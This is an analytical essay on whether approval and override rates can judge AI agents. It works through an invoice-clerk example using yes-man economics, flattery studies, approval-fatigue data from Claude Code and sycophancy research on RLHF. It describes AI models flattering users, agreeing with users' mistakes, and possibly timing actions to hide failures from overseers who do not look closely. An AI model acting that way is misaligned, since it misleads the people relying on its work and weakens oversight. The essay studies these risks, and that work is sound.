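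An invoice agent could likewise return two answers, one that the documents support and one that predicts the clerk's decision. An ordinary override log records only one proposal and the clerk's response to it. Companies that promote agents based on their override rates are therefore using something close to Prendergast's crude contract, whatever a more sophisticated one might achieve.

The simplest remedy in the model is for the boss to keep quiet until the worker has reported. Hanson himself objects that real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear. He suggests that they want to show dominance, or that their own superiors judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. The second explanation could apply in the invoice office. If head office treats a low override rate as proof that the automation project is working, the manager who sponsored the project has little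 reason to hide the clerk's notes from the agent. People may also write notes on a file simply because the notes help them get the work done.

Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, objects that markets already punish firms that rely on yes-men. He argues that these firms lose money and tend to go bankrupt, so the real problem lies in government, where this feedback is weak or absent. He has a point about big mistakes, but a few dozen wrongly paid invoices a year won't bankrupt a company, and its accounts won't show that they were paid because an agent agreed with a clerk.

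### What employees keep to themselves

Economic models predict behaviour by assuming that people respond to incentives in a certain way. The studies below give some idea of how people in organisations actually behave, though none tests Prendergast's model directly.

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees from consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries. Thirty-four of them (85%) had at least once felt unable to tell their bosses about an issue they considered important. Only about half of the 40 felt generally comfortable speaking up. Twenty-six of the 34 who had kept quiet believed that colleagues also knew about the issue and were uncomfortable raising it.

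The interviewees gave several reasons, and most gave more than one:

| Reason for staying silent | Share of the 40 interviewees |
|---|---|
| Fear of a negative label, such as "troublemaker" | 30% |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| Belief that speaking up would change nothing | 25% |
| Fear of punishment, including a lost job or promotion | 22.5% |
| Concern about harming somebody else | 20% |

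Fear of punishment is the closest match to Prendergast's model. One research engineer said rewards at his company went to people who "go along with the plan". A man who worked in information systems had raised a concern about company policies and been told to shut up. He couldn't risk his job, and said the experience had made him a yes-man. Others had never been punished but had seen it happen to a colleague.

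The 85% figure is the share of people who had ever kept quiet about something, so it doesn't measure how often employees withhold objections or how often the objections were right. The interviewees were part-time MBA students who volunteered for the study and were entered in a raffle for a restaurant voucher. They had also kept quiet about much more than disagreement with the boss. The most common topic was the poor performance of a colleague or superior (37.5%), and only 22.5% mentioned disagreeing with company decisions or a boss's position.

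Incentives are also only one reason people stay silent. In three later studies, a laboratory experiment and two surveys, Elizabeth Morrison and colleagues found that feeling powerless played a key role, according to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*. Someone who feels powerless may stay quiet even if their boss would have rewarded the objection.

### Flattery and promotion among executives

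Better evidence that agreement is rewarded comes from senior managers at large American companies. For *The Other Pathway to the Boardroom* (2006), James Westphal and Ithai Stern surveyed 1,012 of them about how they behaved towards their chief executives. The questions covered compliments, personal favours and what psychologists call opinion conformity, such as expressing agreement with the chief executive on strategy without fully sharing the view. Where both sides answered, the chief executives' accounts of this behaviour closely matched the managers' own.

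Westphal and Stern then checked which managers joined another company's board over the next two years. They compared an average manager with one who, over a year, challenged the chief executive's opinion once less, paid two more compliments and did one more favour. The more ingratiating manager was 64% more likely to join a board on which the chief executive sat. About 9% of the manager-board pairings they studied led to an appointment, so a 64% increase would raise the chance to roughly 15%.

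Ingratiation seems to have helped managers get board appointments by winning over the chief executive. Agreeable managers might also be more ambitious or better at their jobs, and Westphal and Stern controlled for experience, friendship, self-promotion and elite education, among other things. Two other results are more convincing evidence against that explanation. Ingratiation had no significant effect on appointments to boards with no connection to the chief executive, where general ability should have helped just as much. It also had no significant effect of its own once they accounted for whether the chief executive had recommended the manager.

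In a follow-up, *Flattery will get you everywhere (especially if you are a male caucasian)*, Westphal and Stern (2007) compared agreement with other ways of getting ahead. They surveyed 760 outside directors, who are supposed to supervise a company's management on behalf of its shareholders. Over two years, 169 of them gained a seat on another board where a fellow director was chief executive or helped choose new members. According to Emerald Group Publishing, a couple of extra compliments, one more favour and one fewer disagreement raised the chance of a seat by more than 70%, while giving advice seven times a year instead of twice raised it by about 30%. Directors who did more to monitor and control management were less likely to gain a seat.

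That last result is the closest these studies come to showing a penalty for dissent, because the survey included a question about how often a director had constructively criticised a management proposal. The study doesn't show whether the criticism was correct, but the labour market for directors apparently penalised it either way, as an override rate does. Women and members of ethnic minorities also gained less from the same ingratiation and lost more for the same monitoring, which looks like the favouritism that Prendergast and Topel describe.

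All of these figures combine agreement with compliments and favours, so we can't tell from them how much holding back a challenge achieves by itself. Westphal and Stern also propose a different mechanism from Prendergast's. They think ingratiation works because people like those who agree with them and feel they owe them something in return, whereas Prendergast's boss needs no feelings about the worker. They cite reviews of earlier research, including an analysis of 69 studies, which found that ingratiation affects liking more than performance ratings. An override is a judgment on a piece of work, so the weaker effect on performance ratings is probably the more relevant one.

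In a later study, Stern and Westphal found that flattery won board seats when its target didn't recognise it as an attempt to gain favour, according to the Kellogg School of Management (2010). An agent's deference could easily go unrecognised too, because it need not include any compliments and a proposal that matches the clerk's opinion looks like good work.

### What agreement does to the boss

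*Set up for a Fall* (Park, Westphal and Stern, 2011) studied the recipients of flattery, surveying 451 chief executives and 3,135 managers and directors who dealt with them. In one year, the average manager or director gave the chief executive a slightly exaggerated compliment on strategy 3.64 times and expressed more agreement than they felt 3.31 times.

Chief executives who received more flattery and conformity rated their own judgment higher relative to how others rated it. Those with more inflated views of themselves changed strategy less when their companies were doing badly, and the poor results tended to continue. At companies with relatively low performance, a rise of one standard deviation in flattery and conformity ultimately raised a chief executive's risk of dismissal by 64%, coincidentally the same figure as in the 2006 study. The market feedback Block describes did arrive, but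 it took several years and penalized the boss instead of the flatterers.

Park and colleagues also counted how often chief executives received negative information from the people they worked with, for example about company performance or the competition. The amount was unrelated to how much flattery and conformity the chief executives received, which complicates the usual picture of a yes-man. Flattered chief executives still heard bad news, and the flattery seems to have done its damage by affecting their confidence. An agent could similarly attach every relevant document to an invoice and still recommend what the clerk already believes.

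Their data are correlations from surveys of American executives, so they can't establish that flattery caused each step. But if something similar happened in the invoice office, the clerk would become more confident in a mistaken belief each time the agent endorsed it, and more likely to override the next agent that got it right.

### From employees to agents

Prendergast's worker conforms because the boss has to pay for effort. An AI agent has no wage or career, and it doesn't find reading delivery notes tedious. This helps the company in one respect. If it weakens a person's incentives so that they stay honest, it loses some of their effort, but an agent would process just as many invoices even if the company ignored its agreement rate entirely.

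The company, however, uses the agreement rate to decide how much to trust the agent, not to motivate it. This would produce yes-men only if training or selection had the effect that pay has in Prendergast's model. That could happen if a vendor trains the agent's model on accepted proposals or if companies keep replacing agents that have worse records, and neither requires the agent to want anything. Without such training or selection, Prendergast's model gives no reason to expect the agent to become more of a yes-man.

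Only some of the evidence on people applies to AI agents. Most of the reasons that Milliken and colleagues heard depend on having a reputation to protect and colleagues to upset. An agent has no such fears, so the 85% is not a guide to how often agents hold back objections. However, a language model learns from text written by people with those fears, and may copy their tact. The boardroom studies are more relevant because they show how the person giving the reward behaves, and in the invoice office that person is still human.

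Agents may also have better information about their reviewers' views than employees have about their bosses'. A worker hears an occasional remark, whereas an agent like Weber and Taneja's Digital Apprentice retrieves relevant past corrections each time it works. In the example, suppose these corrections cut the variance of the noise in the agent's information about the clerk's view from 1 to 0.25. The report closest to the clerk's view now puts about 95% of its weight on that view. Its expected squared error rises to 3.86, barely better than the clerk's own 4, so the proposal reflects almost nothing the agent found in the documents.

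The model applies only where nobody learns the truth. If suppliers complain about every underpayment and auditors find every overpayment, the company can judge the agent by those results and doesn't need to reward agreement. The model fits better when nobody can recount a disputed delivery, or when a wrong payment suits both the supplier and the clerk, so neither has a reason to mention it.

Where the model does apply, a company could test its prediction by removing everything the agent knows about the clerk's opinion. Any agent that had been using that information should then agree with the clerk less often. In the example, an agent that had given the opinion its proper weight becomes slightly less accurate because it has lost a useful clue, and its expected squared error rises from 0.83 to 1. A yes-man becomes much more accurate if it falls back on its own reading of the documents, with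 its error dropping from 3.5 to 1.

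## The view that approvals say more about the reviewer than the agent

An agent can please a clerk only if the clerk reads its proposals. The clerk in the invoice office has phone calls to answer and a month-end deadline, and the agent nearly always resolves exceptions sensibly. By the four-hundredth exception, the clerk may be approving most proposals after a glance at the supplier's name and the total. The agreement rate then stays high whether the agent is accurate, eager to please or careless, because it mainly measures the clerk's habits. On this view, an agent can build a good record without flattering anyone, as long as nobody challenges it.

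Close reading doesn't fully solve the problem. A clerk who has no opinion about an exception before reading the agent's proposal may simply adopt the agent's reasoning. The clerk then approves sincerely, but might have done the same for the opposite proposal.

According to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), an agent whose approvals are a formality has more autonomy in practice than company policy states. A clerk who has stopped checking has in effect already promoted the agent, perhaps weeks before the manager opens the log. The log that is supposed to justify the promotion then includes approvals the clerk gave without checking.

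### How supervising an agent wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI agents damages the abilities that oversight needs. They start from what Bainbridge called the "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared they are to step in when it fails.

In this view, a person using an AI agent wants the task finished but also has to police the agent. The agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and keeps stopping to ask for approval. After enough requests, people stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which engineers call approval fatigue. Because the agent seldom needs correcting, its user also loses track of what it is doing and gets out of practice at the underlying work.

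Approvals partly reflect automation complacency, the tendency to check a machine less closely once it has worked well for a while. This is a problem for any promotion rule based on overrides, because reviewers who trust an agent's good record may miss its errors and so override it less. A related problem, automation bias, is accepting a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and it can affect even people who are paying attention.

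Expertise may not protect against either. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the tool. Six is a small sample, but a hospital would most want readers this skilled to check the tool's results.

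Mitchell and colleagues suggest monitoring a sustained fall in overrides for signs that reviewers are giving in more easily, whereas IDC treats such a fall as the best available evidence for automating an activity. Mitchell and colleagues would also look at how long reviews take. If a clerk spends less and less time on each exception but approves the same share, or spends no longer on complicated exceptions than on simple ones, the clerk may be paying less attention. Review times alone aren't conclusive, because a clerk who has learned the layout of the agent's proposals will also review them faster.

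They also worry about companies treating approvals from tired reviewers as evidence of success. An agent optimised for such approvals could drift towards confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, without any developer intending it. Or an agent that can predict what its overseer won't inspect could choose plans or timing that hide its failures. Both possibilities differ from the yes-man problem because the agent only needs proposals that the clerk won't stop to examine, and doesn't need to know what the clerk believes about an invoice.

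This position paper presents the feedback loop as a possibility. Some of its evidence about AI agents comes from developers who describe how dull and tiring supervision has become. The paper also considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to supervise agents well.

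### What Claude Code users approve

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for permission by default before running commands or changing files. Users approved 97% of these permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But they rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for whole tasks.

The 97% could be appropriate, because most commands are routine and safe. The contrast with plans is better evidence for this view. Anthropic says that when a task takes dozens of actions, users sometimes stop paying attention to the repeated prompts, and that they tend to care most about judging the overall plan. But a plan also gives people more to object to, and someone may reject a sound one because they have changed their mind about the task, so the 39% doesn't measure how many plans had errors.

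Even so, the two rates show how much an agent's record depends on what people are reviewing. Claude Code's agreement rate is 97% for individual actions and 61% for plans. A company with a 95% threshold, which is typical at MetaCTO, would promote the agent based on its rate for actions but not its rate for plans.

Approval rates alone can't show whether people would notice a dangerous action. To find out, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

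The testers were probably less vigilant than developers working on their own code, because they worked in an environment built for the study, where a careless approval couldn't harm a project they cared about. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, though not on what, and that usually makes people more careful. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop from 17% to 5%, but the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may also have clicked fastest from the start.

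Anthropic was also arguing for its own product. It published the figures to explain why it was making "auto mode" the default. In this mode, a classifier that blocks risky actions replaces most permission prompts. The classifier stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers blocked only 6 that the classifier had allowed.

Those counts also suggest that the two checks are not fully independent. Testers did worse on the commands that the classifier missed, where a second opinion would have been most useful. They caught 6 of the 116 commands it missed, or about 5%, and 137 of the 937 it caught, or about 15%. The 5% is rough because it rests on only 6 catches.

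Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the tester study, because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm, but it suggests that users approving actions manually let a fair number of harmful ones through in real use as well.

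By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed. Actions allowed in these ways aren't reviewed, so even bad ones can't lower an agreement rate.

### How much one approval is worth

Some rough arithmetic shows what these rates could mean for a promotion record. Suppose a reviewer approves 97% of sound actions and 86.4% of dangerous ones. Each approval then multiplies the odds that an action is sound by

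0.97 ÷ 0.864 ≈ 1.12

If 5% of an agent's actions are dangerous, an approval lowers the chance that a given action is dangerous only from 5% to 4.5%. A rejection is much more informative, because it raises that chance from 5% to about 19%.

Even a long record doesn't reliably show which agent makes fewer errors. Over 1,240 cases with this reviewer, an agent with a 1% error rate can expect about 39 overrides, and one with a 9% error rate about 49. Either count typically varies by six or seven by chance, so the worse agent will quite often have fewer overrides.

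The second calculation uses IDC's example of 15 overrides in 1,240 cases, a rate of 1.2%. If every override was warranted and the clerk caught errors at the testers' rate of 13.6%, the agent's error rate would be nearly 9% (1.2% divided by 13.6%). The agent would have made about 110 errors, and the clerk would have accepted about 95 of them.

Reviewers did much better in another experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). People who approved an agent's actions step by step refused about 60% of those that overreached, letting through 96 of 238 (40.3%). This result comes from an exploratory analysis. Each participant also faced seven overreaching actions, while Anthropic's testers faced one dangerous command, and people who have already spotted one problem may look harder for the next. The table repeats the invoice calculation for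 each catch rate.

| Share of errors caught | Where the figure comes from | Implied error rate | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Step-by-step approval in the overreach experiment | 2.0% | 10 |
| 17% | Anthropic's testers, early in a session | 7.1% | 73 |
| 13.6% | Anthropic's testers, all sessions | 8.9% | 95 |
| 5% | Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more prompts | 24% | 285 |

These calculations combine figures from different groups and tasks. The 97% comes from developers doing real work and covers all prompts, not just those for sound actions. The 13.6% comes from paid testers in an artificial setting, and IDC invented the 15 overrides. A clerk who knows the suppliers might catch far more mistakes than a tester facing an unfamiliar command, or far fewer if the mistakes are subtle. The calculations can't estimate the error rate of any actual invoice agent.

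### Analysts who followed a coin flip

The testers' failures look like inattention, but in a trial published in October 2026, professionals who spent about an hour on one problem still mostly adopted the agent's view. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to evaluate an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative. Each worked with Claude Code and then recommended whether to extend the service to all farms or discontinue it.

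The analysis involved four choices with two defensible options each, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

- measuring output by yield per hectare or by yield per unit of operating cost
- adjusting for differences in the farms' levels of output, or comparing changes over time
- assessing the whole membership or only the enrolled farms
- weighting farms by production or counting each one equally

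A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for every choice and for the final recommendation. The analysts didn't know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its side, falsify nothing, and change its mind if the data clearly went against it.

On the four analytical choices, participants sided with the agent 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect, about 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But the four earlier coin flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations correctly, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The agent apparently influenced the conclusion mostly through the steps that led to it, although this analysis was exploratory.

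On 77% of the decisions, the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial. On 39% of them, the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. Many analysts probably had no opinion for the agent to overturn. But when analysts had already taken a side and the agent argued for the other one, they switched to the agent's side 60% of the time, more often than the lay people in the diagnosis experiment did.

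Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. They might have left it out because the questions asked for reasons, and an argument can be a good reason regardless of its source. The Transmitter describes a similar gap in an experiment without AI, where estate agents relied on a manipulated listing price as heavily as students did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but the estate agents largely denied it.

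The coin flip in this trial rules out flattery as the main reason for the agreement, because the agent couldn't have chosen its side by working out what the analyst thought. When the two agreed, it was mostly because the analyst had changed their mind or started with no view. An agent that favoured yield per hectare and one that favoured yield per unit of cost would both have built up good approval records while giving opposite advice, so those records would barely help a manager choose between them.

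The trial can't show that the analysts made mistakes, because both options were defensible. Those who followed the agent were no less accurate than those who resisted. Herdagdelen and colleagues point out that researchers usually define overreliance as accepting wrong advice, and that definition requires a right answer. The 86% measures how far the agent's preference moved people, not how often they would approve a bad proposal. It shouldn't go into the odds calculation, even though it is close to the 86.4% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers approved.

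Deferring to the agent may have been sensible. According to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. An analyst who sees the agent write better code might reasonably trust it on judgment calls too, although skill at coding is a poor guide to whether a cooperative should care more about land or money.

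The agent in the trial was told to argue for a side, which most agents are not. But when the researchers ran it without an assigned side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, so it still had consistent preferences. The trial also used a single task with synthetic data. The participants knew the methods but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience of analysis. A clerk who has dealt with the same suppliers for ten years might be harder to sway, although experience and self-rated expertise didn't reliably reduce the effect among the analysts.

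*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 participants, on whether people follow AI advice when it is wrong. The participants answered difficult questions that the AI got wrong, and they could always decline to answer. People with AI advice available almost never declined. They were right about a third as often as people without it, yet nearly twice as confident. It made little difference whether they had requested the advice or it appeared on the screen unrequested.

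In the invoice office, declining to answer means holding the invoice and querying it. A fluent proposal to pay could make the clerk less likely to do that, even when the paperwork doesn't justify a decision. Rewarding accuracy and penalising mistakes helped participants follow the advice less and decline to answer more often, though they still declined far less often than people without AI. The experimenters picked questions that the AI got wrong, so the results show how people respond to bad advice, not how often they receive it.

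### Reviewers who do push back

Claude Code users reject almost two in five plans, which is evidence against the idea that people approve whatever an agent proposes. Complacency alone also doesn't explain how their behaviour changes with experience.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the source of tianpan.co's figures, in which experienced users let Claude Code run without manual approval about twice as often as newer users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is one continuous stretch of the agent's work. Anthropic concludes that as users gain experience, they shift from approving each action to letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs correcting.

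The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote instead that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the numbers, since interruptions nearly doubled but 91% of turns still ran without one. Part of the increase also comes from switching off the approval prompts. Users who do this can no longer reject a prompt, so interrupting is the main way left to stop the agent mid-task.

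Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than correcting them. Across all users, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the 32% figure also holds for experienced users, they correct the agent or fill in context in about 3% of turns. This is a form of active supervision, but it doesn't show how many serious errors they miss.

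The best evidence that fewer interventions reflect competence comes from Anthropic's internal use of its own agent. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on employees' most challenging tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. An override log alone would not show the rise in success. But these employees work for the company that makes the agent, so they may be unusually good at supervising it and unusually well disposed towards it.

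A company that logs only approvals and rejections would misread the experienced users. They would reject less often as they turned off the prompts, and the log would omit the interruptions they made instead. A low override rate can therefore reflect attentive supervision as well as inattention.

### Pleasing, persuading and going unnoticed

An inattentive reviewer helps honest agents by overriding them less often when they are right. In the earlier example, a mistaken but attentive clerk overrode an agent that was always right 40 times and a yes-man only 15 times. If the clerk properly checks just 13.6% of proposals and approves the rest without checking, the overrides fall to about five and two. The agreement rates are then 99.6% and 99.8%, and both agents easily earn a promotion. A company therefore can't have the full yes-man problem and a completely inattentive reviewer at once, because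 pleasing a clerk who barely looks brings almost no advantage.

The clerk's remaining overrides then matter more, and the clerk probably uses them on proposals that stand out. The clerk may approve a wrong sum in the usual format but recheck a correct proposal that opens by disputing the clerk's note. If so, the agent with the best record is one whose proposals look routine. That agent may be accurate, but it gains nothing from raising a warranted objection and may lose an approval. No experiment here measured this directly, though the difference between rejected prompts and rejected plans is consistent with it.

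Persuasion matters more when people read carefully but haven't made up their minds. The analysts' agent did well by speaking first and arguing for one option. An agent selected for approvals in such work would gain from sounding convincing, even if it knew nothing about the reviewer's opinions.

An agent still benefits from pleasing a reviewer who has already taken a side. Analysts who had done so switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and about 7% of the time when it agreed. The agent could therefore expect to end in agreement about 93% of the time if it backed the analyst's view, and 60% of the time if it argued against it. Arguing works surprisingly often, but agreeing is safer, and a promotion threshold of 95% or 98% leaves little room for lost arguments.

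When a clerk approves hundreds of similar invoices, then, the agent is mainly under pressure to go unnoticed. On the few large or unusual exceptions, the pressure shifts towards persuading the clerk if they study the invoice without a settled opinion, and towards pleasing them if they have already written an opinion on the file.

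## Whether training on approval teaches agreement with errors

If the vendor trains the agent's model on the clerk's approvals, what the agent learns depends on what people approve when they are wrong. If they usually welcome a correction, the agent should learn to correct them. Most of the evidence comes from chatbots, which developers have trained on people's ratings for years.

### What raters rewarded in 2023

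*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found that all of them tended to side with the user. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user asked whether it was sure. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, and Meta's Llama 2 was the worst affected.

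To see whether human ratings could be responsible for models agreeing with users' errors, researchers took 15,000 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset in which people had picked the more helpful one. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response people chose, although no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

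The two features conflict when the user is wrong, so Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 misconceptions. For each one, they compared a persuasive response that agreed with the user against a bare correction and a correction that explained the mistake. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing response above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing response, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing response higher 45% of the time. Human raters also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

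This was a hard test, because the agreeing responses were the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts and the human raters couldn't look anything up. Still, it suggests that when an invoice agent disputes a clerk's claim that an invoice is a duplicate, it should attach the two delivery notes and not just propose payment.

Training against this reward model had mixed effects. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, including repeating a user's mistake without correcting it. But when the researchers had an earlier model write up to 32 responses and kept the one with the highest score, that form of sycophancy decreased. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so training on approval can't have been its only cause.

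### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened when the company gave users' approval more influence over GPT-4o, which then powered ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the updated model on 25 April 2025. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

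Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. Those testers' impressions were the only grounds for holding back the update, and OpenAI released it because of the users' ratings, a decision it later called wrong. Two days after the release, it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

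Approval therefore influenced both the model's training and the decision to release it. The release decision more closely resembles promoting the invoice agent, because good numbers from ordinary users outweighed the doubts of a few people who had looked carefully.

OpenAI published this explanation within a week and called it an early assessment. Several things changed at once, so the explanation doesn't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed. But if OpenAI is right about the primary signal, a company that trains an agent on approvals can limit the harm by giving other measures enough weight.

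### How training amplifies a preference

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out mathematically when training on preferences makes a model agree with more false claims. This kind of training is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Take a single prompt in which the user is wrong, such as an invoice file marked "duplicate, do not pay" when there were really two shipments. The theory uses these symbols:

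- *y* is a response the model might give.
- π(*y*) is the probability of that response before training.
- *A*(*y*) is 1 if the response endorses the user's view and 0 if it corrects it.
- *r*(*y*) is the reward model's score for the response.
- β is the strength of the training, meaning how hard it pushes the model towards high scores.

Training tries to raise the average score while keeping the model close to its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the probability of each response after training is

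π(*y*) × exp(β*r*(*y*)) ÷ *Z*

Here exp(β*r*) is the number *e*, about 2.72, raised to the power β*r*. *Z* is the average of exp(β*r*) over the original model's responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The probability of agreeing with the user then changes by

Cov(*A*, exp(β*r*)) ÷ *Z*

Cov is the covariance, the average of the product of two quantities minus the product of their averages. Training makes the model agree more often if and only if this covariance is positive, which means that agreeing responses have a higher average exp(β*r*) than correcting ones.

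Suppose the untrained agent agrees with the clerk's mistaken note 20% of the time and corrects it the other 80%. Agreement scores 1, a correction scores 0, and β is 1. Then exp(β*r*) is 2.72 for agreement and 1 for correction, so *Z* is 0.2 × 2.72 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.34. The covariance is 0.54 − 0.2 × 1.34 = 0.27. Dividing by *Z* gives an increase of 0.20, so training raises the agent's rate of agreement with the mistake from 20% to 40%.

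When training is weak, only the mean scores matter, so agreement rises if agreeing responses score higher on average than corrections. The difference between the two means is the *reward tilt*. Strong training can have a different effect because it gives extra weight to the highest-scoring responses. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing responses score 0 and the tenth scores 5. The mean for agreement is only 0.5, so weak training (β = 0.1) reduces agreement slightly, from 20% to 19.4%. With β = 1, the rare high-scoring responses raise agreement from 20% to 59%.

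A developer can also use a reward model without any further training, by having the model write *N* responses and keeping the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues prove a parallel result for this "best-of-*N*" method. Let *U*(*y*) be the share of the model's responses that score no higher than *y*. Agreement then changes by

*N* × Cov(*A*, *U*ᴺ⁻¹)

Suppose *N* is 2 and every agreeing response outscores every correction. The agreeing responses are then the top fifth of the ranking, so their average *U* is 0.9, compared with 0.5 for all responses. The covariance is 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.08, and doubling it gives 0.16, so agreement rises from 20% to 36%. With 16 responses to choose from, agreement would reach 97%.

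### Where the tilt comes from

In the preference data, only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one, which the paper calls mixed pairs, can create a tilt. For each mixed pair, let *p* be the share of raters who prefer the agreeing response. Under the widely used Bradley–Terry model, the agreeing response's score minus the correcting response's score equals the log-odds of that preference, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). The bias statistic, *B*, is the average log-odds over all mixed pairs, with each response weighted by how often the original model produces it.

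If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, the reward tilt is positive exactly when *B* is positive. If the fit is imperfect, *B* guarantees a tilt towards agreement only when it exceeds a margin that depends on the size of the error in the fit.

*B* can be negative even when most raters prefer agreement. Suppose one agreeing response competes with ten equally likely corrections. Against nine of them, 60% of raters prefer the agreeing response, a log-odds of 0.41. The tenth correction is so clear that only 1% prefer agreement, a log-odds of −4.60. On average, 54% of raters prefer agreement, but *B* is (9 × 0.41 − 4.60) ÷ 10, or about −0.09, because the strong preference for the tenth correction outweighs the nine weak preferences for agreement.

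The table applies the theory to several cases. As in the first example, all agreeing responses have one score and all corrections have another.

| Agreement before training | Raters who prefer the agreeing response | Agreement after weaker training (β = 1) | Agreement after stronger training (β = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | 17% | 8% |
| 20% | 55% | 23% | 41% |
| 20% | 73% | 40% | 97% |
| 1% | 55% | 1.2% | 2.7% |
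| 1% | 73% | 2.7% | 60% |

Training on approval can make a model more or less sycophantic, depending on whether raters lean towards agreement or correction. Strong training turns even a slight lean into a large change. For example, when 55% of raters prefer agreement, a training strength of β = 5 doubles the model's agreement rate.

A model that is confident of the right answer barely changes under weaker training, because it hardly ever produces the agreeing responses that training would reinforce. Shapira and colleagues conclude that confidence effectively eliminates the amplification. The last row suggests this protection has limits, since strong training on a clear preference could still take a model from 1% to 60%. An invoice agent would also be least confident when there is little paperwork, which is when it is hardest to tell whether the clerk's note is right.

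### Testing the theory on reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor responses that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added pressure from a mistaken user, who either tentatively suggested a wrong answer or questioned the model's first answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and publicly available reward models scored them all.

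The reward models gave agreeing responses a higher average score than corrective ones on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and a lower score on the rest. The share where agreement scored higher was similar across question sets and reward models, and slightly larger when the user questioned the model's first answer.

They then had a different model write responses to the same prompts, without telling it which side to take, and picked the highest-scoring of *N* responses to each. As *N* grew, the chosen responses became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward tilted towards agreement and less sycophantic on the others. The tilt therefore predicted the direction of the change, even though it was measured on another model's responses. But reward models both measured the tilt and chose the responses, so the test confirms the effect of a tilt without showing how often human raters would create one.

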